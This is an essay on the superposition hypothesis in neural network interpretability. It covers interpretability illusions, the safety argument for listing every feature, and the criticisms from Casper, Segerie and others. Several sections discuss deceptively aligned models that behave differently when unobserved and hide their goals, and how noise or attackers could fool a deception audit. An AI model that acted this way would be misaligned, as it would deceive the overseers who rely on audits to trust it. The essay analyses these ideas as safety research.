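Other neurons in language models seemed to have a clear meaning, but it changed with the text used to test them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined a Google language model using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. For each neuron, it looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated the neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events, or perhaps just began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. For the neurons studied, annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences, but they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

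Superposition would explain why a neuron's strongest activations depend on the collection of text. If several features share the neuron, its strongest activations will come from whichever of them is common in that collection. Gurnee and colleagues made this connection when they warned against judging neurons by their top examples. For one of their polysemantic neurons, 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", and nobody could have guessed the neuron's many other triggers from those examples.

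Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion when they replaced neurons with random directions, 82 per cent of which showed a pattern. They gave a different explanation, attributing the illusion to the data, the geometry of the model's vectors and the annotators. The four collections lie in separate regions of the vector space, so the sentences that activate a direction most strongly in each collection come from different regions. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to be related. People also see patterns easily, and the annotators agreed on a pattern in 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

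The BERT illusion is more a warning about method than evidence for superposition. Bolukbasi and colleagues did mention that a direction could line up with several concepts at once, which is compatible with superposition, but that can happen even in a network with no more features than dimensions. Their "neurons" were also the coordinates of the model's final output vector. No activation function acts on these coordinates separately, so they aren't neurons by the definition that Anthropic's researchers later adopted, and there was little reason to expect them to be cleaner than random directions.

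Superposition more plausibly explains a related problem, that a neuron can be easy to interpret when it fires strongly but hard to interpret when it fires weakly. The toy networks had such neurons, and the SoLU experiment could easily miss them because the raters judged neurons by their strongest activations. One of the three raters was less willing to ignore weaker activations, and judged only about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40. Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because further experiments had made them doubt that neurons with interpretable strong activations are usually interpretable overall. This weakens their main result, since SoLU may have made neurons easier to interpret when they fire strongly without making them monosemantic.

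### The missing larger structure

Researchers had also found order in vision networks on a larger scale than single circuits. Features often come in families that differ in one variable, as curve detectors differ in orientation. When a network's architecture has parallel branches, similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch, which researchers called branch specialization. Olah put a lot of weight on such findings in *Interpretability Dreams*. A large model may have too many features for anyone to study individually, and he hoped they would turn out to be organized, much as a large database is understandable because it has a structure.

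Researchers had found little of this order in language models, and Olah argued that extensive superposition had made it much harder to discover there. He also gave superposition as the likely reason that branch specialization breaks down in the later layers of branched networks. Features interfere least when those that share neurons are as unrelated as possible. A neuron's weights then connect it to many unrelated parts of the network, so grouping neurons by their connections obscures how the features are organized, even if they are neatly arranged.

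This makes sense, but it was an inference from the theory. Olah cited no experiment in which anyone had undone the superposition in a later layer and found the missing order. Later layers also differ from early ones in other ways. For example, their features are more abstract and may not divide as neatly into groups, even without superposition. The SoLU models, in which more neurons were readable, did offer one encouraging hint. The team found three neurons that fired on the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, but not on the English word. Olah took neurons like these as a simple feature family with two variables, the word and the language.

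### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

A neuron can respond to unrelated features even if the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer of ten neurons represents ten features along directions at right angles, but none of these directions line up with the neurons. Every neuron then responds to several features, although no features are in superposition. Rotating the axes to match the features would make the whole layer readable at once, but no such rotation would exist under the superposition hypothesis.

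Lecomte and colleagues proposed that polysemanticity arises partly by chance. As *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) summarizes their finding, the random weights at the start of training can place a neuron near several concepts even when the network has enough capacity for all of them. If polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, adding neurons should reduce it, and preventing it should make the network perform worse. If it comes from chance, it may persist in a larger network, and removing it might barely affect performance. The first SoLU models performed poorly, which supports the shortage explanation, but both causes could operate in the same network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

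*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) challenged a more basic assumption, that directions are the right units. A neuron with a ReLU is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of neurons that are on, a ReLU network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. The possible patterns divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes, each with its own function. On this view, a direction can look polysemantic because it runs through regions with different meanings. If features are directions, doubling an activation vector should make the same features twice as strong, but if meaning depends on the region, doubling can move the vector across a boundary and change its meaning for the later layers.

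Some features may also need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A researcher who assumes that every feature is a single direction might count seven features in a plane and take this for superposition. But a model can use the order of the days on the circle to work out which day comes two days later, whereas in superposition the overlap between neighbouring directions is only noise. Elhage and colleagues had already discussed multidimensional features in an appendix to the toy-model paper. A few circular features don't refute superposition, which only requires that many other features are directions, but they do make features harder to count.

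Some of the evidence for polysemanticity may be an artefact of how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work overlooked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that fires on both "river bank" and "savings bank" may just be detecting the word "bank". Another common measure compares which neurons respond most to different classes of text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that in GPT-2, more than 60 per cent of the most active neurons were the same for favourable and unfavourable film reviews. But these reviews differ in little except their verdict, so neurons that respond to film reviews in general would produce the same overlap.

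### Evidence from larger models

The most ambitious recent test concerns the steady fall of a language model's loss as the model grows. Liu and colleagues trained toy models in which they could control the amount of superposition. When superposition was weak, the way loss fell with the number of dimensions depended on how common each feature was, but when it was strong, loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies. Strong superposition therefore predicts that loss falls as 1/*m* to the power 1, where *m* is the number of dimensions. They then fitted a curve to four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found a power of 0.91 ± 0.04 for the part of the loss that depends on model size. Another laboratory's published results on the Chinchilla models implied a power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

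This agreement is impressive for such a simple model, but it is weaker evidence about hidden neurons than it may seem. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined only the table of weights that turns a model's final vector into a score for every token. Such a table has more than 50,000 rows and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows have to overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*, but randomly chosen directions would show the same trend. The match in the loss is more informative, though Liu and colleagues had to assume that the error from the intermediate layers shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis didn't measure those layers, where researchers had trouble interpreting the neurons.

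Superposition may also help to explain adversarial examples, small changes to an input that make a network go wrong. When many features overlap slightly, each can add a little interference, and an attacker can choose a change that makes the interference add up. In the 2022 toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Stevinson and colleagues gave a small artificial network as many dimensions as it had classes to distinguish. The directions for the classes settled at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers, the pattern of successful attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer before the output. Shi and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause this weakness in controlled cases, but that it's still unclear how often it does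 so in ordinary deep networks.

### Could the hypothesis have failed?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the superposition hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed" if neural networks couldn't represent more features than they have neurons. The toy models could have failed this test. They passed, but the test only addressed whether superposition is possible.

The hypothesis was much harder to refute for real networks. Nobody could count the features in a layer without an agreed definition of a feature, and without a measure of how important or rare features were, readable and unreadable neurons fitted the theory equally well. In the SoLU experiment, for example, the initial drop in performance supported superposition. When the drop disappeared, that could have counted against superposition, but the team explained it by hidden features. They had theoretical and experimental grounds for this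 explanation, but it meant that neither outcome would have settled the matter.

More specific versions of the hypothesis made predictions that could have failed. The three "social security" neurons might not have given a clear signal when added together, and the early layers might have lacked the predicted combination of weights and biases, but both predictions held. It is now hard to argue that language models contain no superposition, and superposition is clearly the best available explanation for the early-layer neurons that respond to word sequences.

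There is much less support for the broader claim that superposition was the main reason language models had been hard to interpret. Nobody has shown what share of unreadable neurons it accounts for, and its role in hiding larger structure was a conjecture. Even if a method undid superposition completely, researchers would still have to deal with misleading samples of text and features that take more than one dimension.

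## The safety argument: listing every feature

Near the end of the toy-model paper, in a section called "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues explained why they cared so much about superposition. They believed it blocked the most promising route they could see to showing that a neural network will never do certain harmful things. The argument takes up only a few paragraphs and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, it runs roughly like this:

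1. People who build an AI system want to be confident that it will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate them.
2. This is a claim about everything the system might do, including on inputs that nobody has tried, so testing alone can't establish it.
3. Features are the basic units of a network's computation. With a complete list of them, researchers could make statements about all of the units and go on to rule out whole types of circuit.
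4. In a network with superposition, features don't correspond to neurons, so researchers can't get the list by going through the neurons.
5. Anyone who wants to make such claims by this route therefore has to solve superposition first.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Elhage and colleagues wanted a universal quantifier, a way to make claims about every unit of a network's computation. Checking every input is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens. A list of features might have many millions of entries, but someone could in principle get to the end of it. The researchers also hoped that such a list, because it covers the whole network, would help with "unknown unknowns", the dangers that nobody has thought to test for. They called a complete list only "a significant step" towards saying that certain circuits don't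 exist, which is less than a proof of safety.

In the toy networks, features that tended to occur together often ended up at right angles, so on a narrow range of inputs a researcher could treat the network as if it had no superposition. This is easier than listing every feature, and it might be enough to understand how a model handles French recipes. But a safety claim has to hold for all inputs, including kinds that never came up in training, and Elhage and colleagues doubted that combining such local accounts would ever support one. For the same reason, they were encouraged by the sharp transitions in their toy models, which suggested that one might eliminate superposition altogether rather than just reduce it, though probably with a large loss in performance.

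### Listing features and unfolding activations

Elhage and colleagues call any method that lets researchers list all of a network's features a "solution to superposition". They treat this as equivalent to "unfolding" the network's activations into those of the larger network it simulates, in which every feature has its own neuron. One direction of the equivalence is easy to see, because someone who can compute the larger network's activations can list its features by listing its neurons.

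The other half of the task is to work out from an activation vector *h* how strongly each feature is active, given a list of every feature's direction. Since there are more features than dimensions, many sets of strengths produce the same *h*. Compressed sensing picks the set with the fewest active features, which is very probably the right one if features are sparse enough.

For example, a network might represent three features as directions pointing to the corners of a triangle, an arrangement that also appeared in the toy networks. The directions could be *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is active, with strength 0.8, the network's activation vector is (−0.4, 0.69). The strengths (0, 0.8, 0) produce this vector, but so do (0.3, 1.1, 0.3). The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the vector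 unchanged. Of all the sets of strengths that produce this vector, only (0, 0.8, 0) has a single active feature, so it is the natural choice if features are rare.

The triangle also shows why researchers can't build the list by elimination. Without superposition, they could find one interpretable direction, remove it from all the activation vectors and look for the next in what remains, as in the Gram–Schmidt process. But removing *d*₁ from the triangle leaves a single line, on which *d*₂ and *d*₃ point in opposite directions. Removing that line leaves nothing. They would end up with two directions for three features, and the second direction would mix *d*₂ and *d*₃.

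Part of the fifth step is true by definition, because solving superposition is defined as being able to list the features. Whether any actual method, such as dictionary learning, meets this definition is an open question, and a method that recovers only most of the features does not. The equivalence also applies only to activations. A researcher can read off which features are active from an unfolded activation vector, but not how the network computed them or what it will do with them.

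### Every capable model will represent deception

In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues ruled out the simplest audit, which would be to check that the list contains no deception feature. They expected any model that has to represent the world to represent its unsavoury parts too. For example, a model needs to represent deceit to follow a spy novel or recognize a fraudulent email. They therefore suggested a subtler claim, that none of the features for deceptive behaviour take part in circuits X, Y and Z.

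The auditor now needs much more, including every feature related to deception, every circuit where deception would be dangerous, and good evidence that the two don't connect. Reading the connections requires the feature directions at both ends, so this version of the claim also depends on solving superposition. But the footnote doesn't explain how to choose X, Y and Z. An honest model needs its knowledge of deception to answer a question about a suspicious email well, and a dishonest model might use the same knowledge to lie. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to understand what a circuit does, and a list of its features may not be enough.

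### Olah's "north star"

In May 2023, eight months after the toy-model paper, Olah restated the argument as a "north star" for Anthropic's interpretability research, with "a significant chance of not working". He explained that machine learning normally measures average performance over some distribution of inputs, while a claim like "a model will never lie" is about the worst case, on inputs that may look nothing like the training data. The only thing he thought made the task slightly easier was that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, and he admitted that it was very unclear how to capture that idea.

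Olah thought there might be a path for someone "extremely ambitious" if researchers could solve both superposition and scalability. A complete set of features might then give them a way to talk about all of a model's behaviour, at least "in some sense". He called this a "vague, highly speculative idea". He was much more tentative than the 2022 wording, and he made explicit that solving superposition would not be enough.

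Scalability is a problem because a complete list of features could be too long for anyone to read. Olah hoped the features would turn out to be organized, which would make the length easier to handle. He also considered having AI systems read the list. He mentioned a recent proof of concept by Bills and colleagues and accepted that this approach might prove necessary, but auditors who rely on one AI system to judge the safety of another need a reason to trust the first. Olah expected that many ways around this problem would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods, which would reduce its value as an independent check.

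### Is there a complete list to find?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who argued in August 2023 against most of the safety case for interpretability, thought the plan to list every feature had no chance of working. One of his reasons was that researchers had still not defined a feature, and he suspected that the concept was inherently fuzzy. This is a serious problem for the third step, because researchers can't know that a list is complete unless they know what would count as a missing entry.

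Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, developed the objection in more detail in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He distinguished two claims that people tend to conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent many things as directions, and he thought the evidence for this was good. The strong claim is that a network's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. Only the strong claim implies that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, and Smith doubted that listing and checking every feature was a good strategy if it is false.

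He gave several reasons to think it is false. Some concern where one feature ends and the next begins. It isn't clear whether "dog" and "greyhound" are two features or variations of one. A model that recognizes three colours and three shapes might need only six features, but a researcher who wanted a longer list could find nine, one for each coloured shape. The longer list would be more detailed but describe the model less well. Other features may have no meaning visible in the model's inputs or outputs. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that nobody would understand without understanding the program around it.

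Smith's most troubling example for the safety argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess-playing system might contain an explicit rule for how knights move, or it might just have circuits and habits that together produce legal knight moves. In the second case, the system follows the rule, but no feature represents it. If a model's tendency to deceive were tacit in this way, a perfect list of its features might not include it.

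In response to the complaint about definitions, Elhage and colleagues said it was probably important not to settle on one too early. They cited the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who had shown how much mathematicians gain by rethinking their definitions. That attitude is reasonable in exploratory research, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to certify that nothing is missing.

A better reply doesn't depend on the definition. Researchers could replace the network's activations with what their list accounts for and check whether the network still behaves the same. If it does, whatever they left out evidently made no difference on those inputs. Gabriel Goh's comment under Hubinger's 2019 post on Olah's views gives a similar standard, that an interpretable version should be able to replace the original network. But this test uses a sample of inputs, and the list was meant to support claims about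 inputs outside any sample. Also, if the knowledge is tacit, the rebuilt network could pass the test even though the list contained nothing an auditor would recognize as a tendency to deceive.

### Dangerous combinations of harmless features

Segerie's main objection was that danger isn't a property of single features. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that spots weapons in luggage. He compared features to atoms, since one can tell little about whether a substance is dangerous from the atoms in it. People fear broad abilities in AI systems, such as hacking or awareness of their own situation, and these draw on many ordinary features. Features that represent the date, the model's location and its users' needs provide much of the basis for situational awareness, but removing them would make the model less useful.

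This is a strong objection to checking features one at a time. But Elhage and colleagues had already conceded the point in their footnote, when they moved the claim from features to circuits. A million features form about 500 billion pairs alone, but an auditor wouldn't have to try every combination, because the weights show which features affect one another. Segerie thought the circuit version was the same plan in different terms and no more promising. He also pointed out that some of a system's reasoning may take place outside the network. For example, if a model follows instructions it finds in a book, studying its weights won't reveal those instructions.

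*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, gives up the goal of listing every feature. It agrees that understanding AI systems down to every neuron is neither likely nor desirable, and proposes relying on a separation of scales, an idea from physics. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without knowing the crystal structure of its steel, because the small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain. Neural networks might have similar levels, with simple operations on words at the bottom and behaviours such as logical reasoning and deception higher up. If only a few of these high-level behaviours are active whenever a model produces a token, checking each token for deception could take little work.

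This picture is plausible, and it avoids having to judge millions of features separately. But the original argument was meant to let developers vouch for a model in advance, while the reply describes a monitor that watches the model as it runs. The monitor also depends on the separation holding when it matters. The author grants that this may be hard to prove, but adds that a technique based on unproven assumptions is still worthwhile if it happens to keep people safe. That's true, but developers who can't tell whether the assumption holds don't know whether the technique is keeping people safe. The author aimed only to show that interpretability isn't hopeless, and he gave none of his scenarios more than an even chance. He also thought it very likely that artificial general intelligence would arrive before researchers have even crude tools for tracking deception from inside a model.

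A monitor would also need testing. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that researchers can't yet test deception detectors properly, because they lack examples of AI behaviour they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The same shortage would affect anyone trying to decide which circuits belong among X, Y and Z.

### A deceiver that isn't thinking about deception

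Segerie also cited Evan Hubinger's argument in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*. Hubinger was concerned with models that appear to share their developers' goals only because this helps them pursue a different goal later. Developers might catch such a model by finding that it behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, but tricking an advanced model into believing this could be hard. Hubinger thought it would be ideal to find the deception in advance by looking inside the model, but suspected that this required better tools than anyone might ever build.

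Even very good tools might find nothing, he added, because a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about its deception. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for waking up in a jungle. The model may have concluded only that doing what its overseers want is a good way to gain influence, and would work out the rest if an opportunity arose.

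The best argument for listing every feature is that a complete list would cover more than what a model is computing at the moment. A circuit that has never been active is still present in the weights, and someone who knew all the features and connections could find it there. This gives listing one advantage over a monitor that checks each token, which can detect deception only once it is under way.

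The answer works only if the model contains a circuit for deception, and Hubinger's model might not. It may contain a good understanding of people, a general ability to plan and a goal that its developers didn't intend, and it could use these to produce a deceptive plan when one would serve that goal. An auditor would then have to recognize the goal and predict how the model would pursue it in a situation that has never come up. That is much harder than showing that two known circuits don't connect.

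Dictionary learning also has a practical limit. It works from activations recorded while the network processes a sample of text, so it can't find a feature that is never active in that sample. It would be especially likely to miss features that a deceptive model uses only when a rare opportunity arises. In a network trained without superposition, the features would be the neurons, and researchers could count them all, including any that had never fired. Elhage and colleagues discussed both approaches as ways to solve superposition, but only the second would support claims about features that were never active in the sample.

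### Small changes to the input

In February 2023, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper questioned whether anyone could make reliable claims about all of a network's behaviour. Neural networks often behave unexpectedly when an input changes slightly, sometimes by too little for a person to notice. A claim about what a model will never do has to cover every such change. Casper also pointed out that other researchers already had methods for proving formal guarantees about neural networks, but that these had not entered mainstream engineering practice.

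Olah's restriction to deliberate failures excludes some of these cases. A model that calls a photograph of a panda a gibbon because of added noise has made a mistake but hasn't lied. Still, an attacker might use the same kind of trick to trigger a harmful behaviour that the model does have. If superposition is partly responsible for adversarial examples, as the toy models suggested, solving superposition might also make networks harder to fool.

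Whether it would do so depends on the type of solution. A dictionary leaves the network as it was, with all its interference. Suppose an auditor has unfolded the activations and shown that, in the clean version, only real evidence of deception activates the deception feature. In the actual network, 20 unrelated features that each add a false reading of 0.1 along the deception feature's direction would have the same effect there as a deception feature with strength 2. This may almost never happen by chance, but an attacker can search for it. The actual network is a noisy copy of the one the auditor has studied, so a claim about every input also needs a limit on the noise. Elhage and colleagues didn't include this step in their argument.

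*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* also discusses an even more general objection to claims about all behaviour. Results from cryptography imply that a network could in principle hide deceptive behaviour so well that no feasible inspection would find it. The author accepts this but doubts that ordinary training produces such networks. He argues that nobody can prove much about arbitrary computer programs either, yet engineers regularly prove useful things about the programs they write, including parts of operating systems. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the mathematics settles the matter. It gives less reason to think that checking a trained network is feasible, because programmers can structure their code to make it easy to check, while nobody designs the inside of a trained network.

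### What a solution is needed for

The fifth step is a claim about what is necessary, and it holds best for circuits, which researchers can't trace until they have found the features. Elhage and colleagues added that superposition also undermines much simpler methods. For instance, one might check whether a model is being manipulative by measuring how similar its activations are to its activations on known examples of manipulation. With superposition, unrelated features can have overlapping directions, so high similarity may not indicate manipulation. Solving superposition would make this check more accurate, but the check can still be useful despite some error.

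Other kinds of safety work don't need a solution to superposition. Developers can test how a model behaves when its input suggests nobody is watching without knowing any of its features, and existing methods for proving guarantees about networks don't start from a list of features. A researcher also doesn't need every feature to find one deceptive circuit, which is why Neel Nanda called detecting deception a much lower bar than a full audit.

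A solution to superposition would let researchers describe any activation vector in terms of features and give them a sound starting point for reading the weights, but it would not be enough to show that a model will never deceive anyone. For that, they would also have to understand the model's circuits at full scale, decide which of them count as deceptive, and show that neither interference nor a plan formed on the spot could produce deception. They would also need a complete or nearly complete list of features. If a model has ten million features and a method finds 99.9 per cent of them, 10,000 are still missing, and the few that matter for safety could be among them.

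## Which of the critics' complaints the argument answered

Elhage and colleagues published "Toy Models of Superposition" in September 2022, five months before the fullest criticism of mechanistic interpretability from within AI safety appeared. So their argument can't have been a reply to that criticism, although people later used it as one.

Stephen Casper made the criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a twelve-post series that appeared in February 2023. He began by observing that engineers made little use of interpretability research on real problems, even though there was a lot of it. Olah and Nanda gave him comments, and he credited Nanda with correcting a mistake in a draft.

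In May 2023, Olah discussed scale, one of Casper's worries, in "Interpretability Dreams", but he named no critic. He wrote that nearly all of the essay's ideas had already appeared in earlier papers but were easy to miss there. He also admitted that his team's focus on foundations had often left its plan for large models unclear. The essay restates an agenda, though Olah clearly knew that people doubted it.

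On 17 August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacked that agenda in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He had read Olah's essay and Anthropic's research updates up to July, and he was sceptical that dictionary learning would solve superposition. The direct replies to critics are mostly in the comments under his post and Casper's. The two sides weren't sharply divided, however. Casper, Nanda and researchers from Anthropic later joined Sharkey, Chughtai and others in writing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a list of the field's unsolved problems.

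Casper's four complaints about the research itself were that it relied on cherry-picked examples, studied toy tasks, needed too much human effort, and had produced no tools that could compete with other methods.

### Cherry-picked examples

Casper criticized a 2017 paper by Olah and others on feature visualization, which means generating images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The images at the top of the paper are strikingly clear. Casper compared them with images he considered typical, taken from a deep layer of another vision network, which were much harder to make out. The paper also described one neuron as responding to cats, foxes and car bonnets, but Casper thought the bonnets looked more like pool tables.

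The paper had checked such readings against the photographs that activated the neuron most. Casper asked why researchers shouldn't just use the photographs, and cited an experiment by Borowski and colleagues in which people predicted a neuron's responses better from photographs than from generated images. A commenter replied that several neurons may fire on similar photographs while responding to different details in them, and that generated images can reveal the difference. Casper accepted that generated images could supplement photographs but wanted evidence that they helped people do something.

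Casper had a similar objection to the circuits of 2020. A large network contains so many neurons and weights that anyone who looks long enough will find a few that seem to fit together. Olah and colleagues had picked out some of these and offered an interpretation of each, without correcting for the other places they might have looked. Casper thought this was a good way to find hypotheses but not an acceptable standard for work meant to keep people safe. He made an exception for the later, more detailed study of curve detectors, which he thought left little room for doubt.

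Superposition partly explains the cherry-picking. In the toy networks, the most important and common features often had a neuron to themselves, while the others shared neurons. If real networks are similar, a typical layer has some neurons that represent one feature and many that represent several, so a researcher who wants to show a clear example has to select one. But this only explains why clear examples were scarce. Even without a theory, researchers could have reported how scarce they were. Elhage and colleagues did report this in their study of softmax linear units.

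Casper also criticized that study, calling it a textbook case of evaluation by intuition because it measured how easily people could think of a hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis was useful. Elhage and colleagues later doubted the measure themselves, which supports his complaint. Superposition makes the complaint more serious, because the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may not show all its meanings.

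### Toy tasks

Casper also objected that researchers kept choosing small, convenient tasks and seldom explained why. In his replies to comments, he asked people who had studied how a language model chooses between "a" and "an" how they had picked that task. It seemed easy to probe for, and he worried that such results could come from trying many simple tasks and reporting one that worked. His deeper objection was that people can easily guess how a network might solve such a task. Nobody needs a neural network for a problem that a simple program can solve, and he expected the failures of advanced AI systems to have much less obvious causes.

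The superposition argument explains why researchers studied such simplified models, but not why they chose the tasks they did. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their 2021 work partly because they couldn't make sense of the neurons. But a researcher limited to attention layers can still look for behaviour that matters to safety, or at least say how they chose what to study.

"Toy Models" is even further from practice than most of the work Casper criticized, since its data were artificial as well. But it does well by a standard Casper proposed. He welcomed exploratory research as long as researchers could explain how it might lead to practical methods, and he added that if the explanation depended on a problem nobody was working on, perhaps somebody should work on it. Elhage and colleagues gave such an explanation in their section on strategy, and superposition was the missing step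 they chose to work on. This defence works well for a toy model of superposition but doesn't extend to a study of "a" and "an".

### Dependence on human effort

When researchers did explain part of a network, they usually did it by hand, which took experts a lot of time. Casper thought the hardest part was forming a hypothesis about which algorithm the network had learned. He compared this to writing a program from examples of what it should do, or translating a program into another language, both of which are hard to automate. On a toy task the difficulty disappears, because an expert can guess the algorithm. He therefore argued that automating the search for hypotheses was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability that AI safety researchers should prioritize for now.

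A commenter thought full automation was a slightly higher bar than necessary, and that it would be enough if human labour grew very slowly with the size of the network, for instance with its logarithm. Going from a million neurons to a billion would then take one and a half times as much work instead of a thousand times as much.

Segerie gave two examples of how far the field was from this. In the first, Wang and colleagues had traced how the language model GPT-2 small chooses the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. Their circuit explains why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but not why these two names are the candidates. Segerie estimated that fully explaining the circuit and the method would take a three-hour video. The second example was induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed its last occurrence. Researchers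 refined their account of these heads four times before it recovered 86 per cent of a two-layer model's performance on their measure.

These examples suggest a limit to what superposition can explain. Both are mainly about attention heads, which researchers could study without first working out what individual neurons mean, and the work was still very slow. Superposition makes such work slower because a weight between two polysemantic neurons stands for many connections at once. With a clean list of features, researchers would know what the parts of an algorithm were, but they would still have to work out the algorithm.

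### Olah's answer on scale

Olah suggested several ways researchers might cope with large models. The space of possible activations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can explore it directly. Researchers study features so that they can reason about this space one feature at a time. If there turn out to be too many features, Olah hoped to make the problem manageable again by finding an organization among the features themselves.

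Families of similar features were the simplest kind of organization. Olah had seen such families in vision models, and he imagined that large language models might have one for prominent people or one for emotions. He also hoped that the weights would show which features belong together. Parallel branches in a vision network make groupings of neurons visible, and a small experiment had found the same groupings, arranged along several axes, in a network without branches. If related features are more strongly connected than unrelated ones, researchers could in principle use the weights of any network to map how its features are organized.

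Universality across networks would also reduce the work, because what researchers learned about one model would help with the next. At best, they could compile something like a periodic table of features. At worst, as Olah and colleagues had written in 2020, they would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Finally, AI systems might do the interpreting. Olah had doubts about trusting an AI with this, and he also disliked the idea as a matter of taste. He compared it to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can follow. He was more enthusiastic about a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people check the important parts.

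Nearly all the directions in Olah's essay depend on solving superposition. He expected superposition to hide feature families and the organization of the weights, and he said the automated methods he knew of would still require solving it. He didn't say this about universality in particular, but he presented all the essay's directions as ones that might open up once researchers had overcome the present difficulties.

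His answer gives a sensible reason to work on superposition first, but each of the hopes is a guess about what researchers will find afterwards. Organization would also help people more in understanding a model than in auditing it. If a model has ten million features in families of 100, an expert has only 100,000 families to learn, but an auditor looking for one dangerous feature can't assume that it behaves like the rest of its family. Universality has a similar weakness, because a list of features that recur in many models omits any that are unique to one.

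In the comments under Segerie's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how long a good explanation of a whole model might be. He assumed that human concepts could make it up to 1,000 times shorter than the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, the explanation would still be at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. The figure is only a rough guess, but it suggests that automation is the part of Olah's answer most likely to be needed. Automation was also the part Olah liked least and the part closest to what Casper had asked for.

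### No competitive tools

Casper considered the lack of useful tools disappointing in a field so central to AI safety. He listed other researchers' practical results and asked readers how impressed they would be if someone had achieved the same results by analysing circuits. He argued that people shouldn't judge interpretability by an easier standard just because it is difficult and interesting.

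Segerie was sceptical about the safety value of three of these results. Bau and colleagues (2018) found the units most responsible for trees in an image-generating network, and switching them off removed the trees from its pictures of churches. Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) scored the units of an image classifier by how much they contributed to its weaknesses, and removing some of them seemed to make it more robust against certain attacks. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognize descriptions of injuries and reduced the share it missed from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent, mostly with the help of people who rewrote sentences to fool it. Even the improved classifier could still be fooled with the right tools, and the time needed to find an example that fooled it rose only from 13 minutes to 26.

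A defender could fairly say that superposition had held back tools that work on a network's internals. Switching off a polysemantic neuron affects everything else the neuron represents, so such edits are bound to be imprecise. But Bau and Ghorbani got practical results from individual units without solving superposition, so it must have been more a handicap than an absolute barrier.

The superposition argument also doesn't address whether interpretability tools work better than competing methods. Ziegler and colleagues improved their classifier mainly by collecting better training examples, which would work equally well in a network without superposition. Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would still have to show that tools based on it work better than simpler methods. In a later review of his own post, Segerie still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that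 did so outside toy models, unless the goal was interpretability itself. The argument answered Casper's complaint about results only with a reason to expect them later.

### What defenders replied

In the first comment under Segerie's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Segerie was wrong to demand a detailed account of the benefits from such new research. He wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding it. He thought interpretability was worth pursuing because it was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

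Another commenter suggested that interpretability research mostly collects interesting facts, and that researchers should start from mathematical theories of deep learning instead. Ngo replied that much of the most promising work had been on fundamental phenomena such as superposition and induction heads. Superposition is a reasonable defence here, because a general explanation of why neurons are hard to read contributes more to science than finding another circuit for a specific task.

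Ngo's argument does less to justify the research on safety grounds. One critic in the thread drew a comparison with superconductors. Physicists may never find out how a superconductor works, and even if they do, designing one that factories can produce cheaply is a separate problem that may take decades more. Similarly, someone could solve superposition completely and still not know how to build a safe model. Segerie raised a related question when he asked what one more hour of interpretability research would achieve compared with an hour spent on something else. Ngo's argument shows that the research is worthwhile, but it doesn't settle how much of a small field should work on it.

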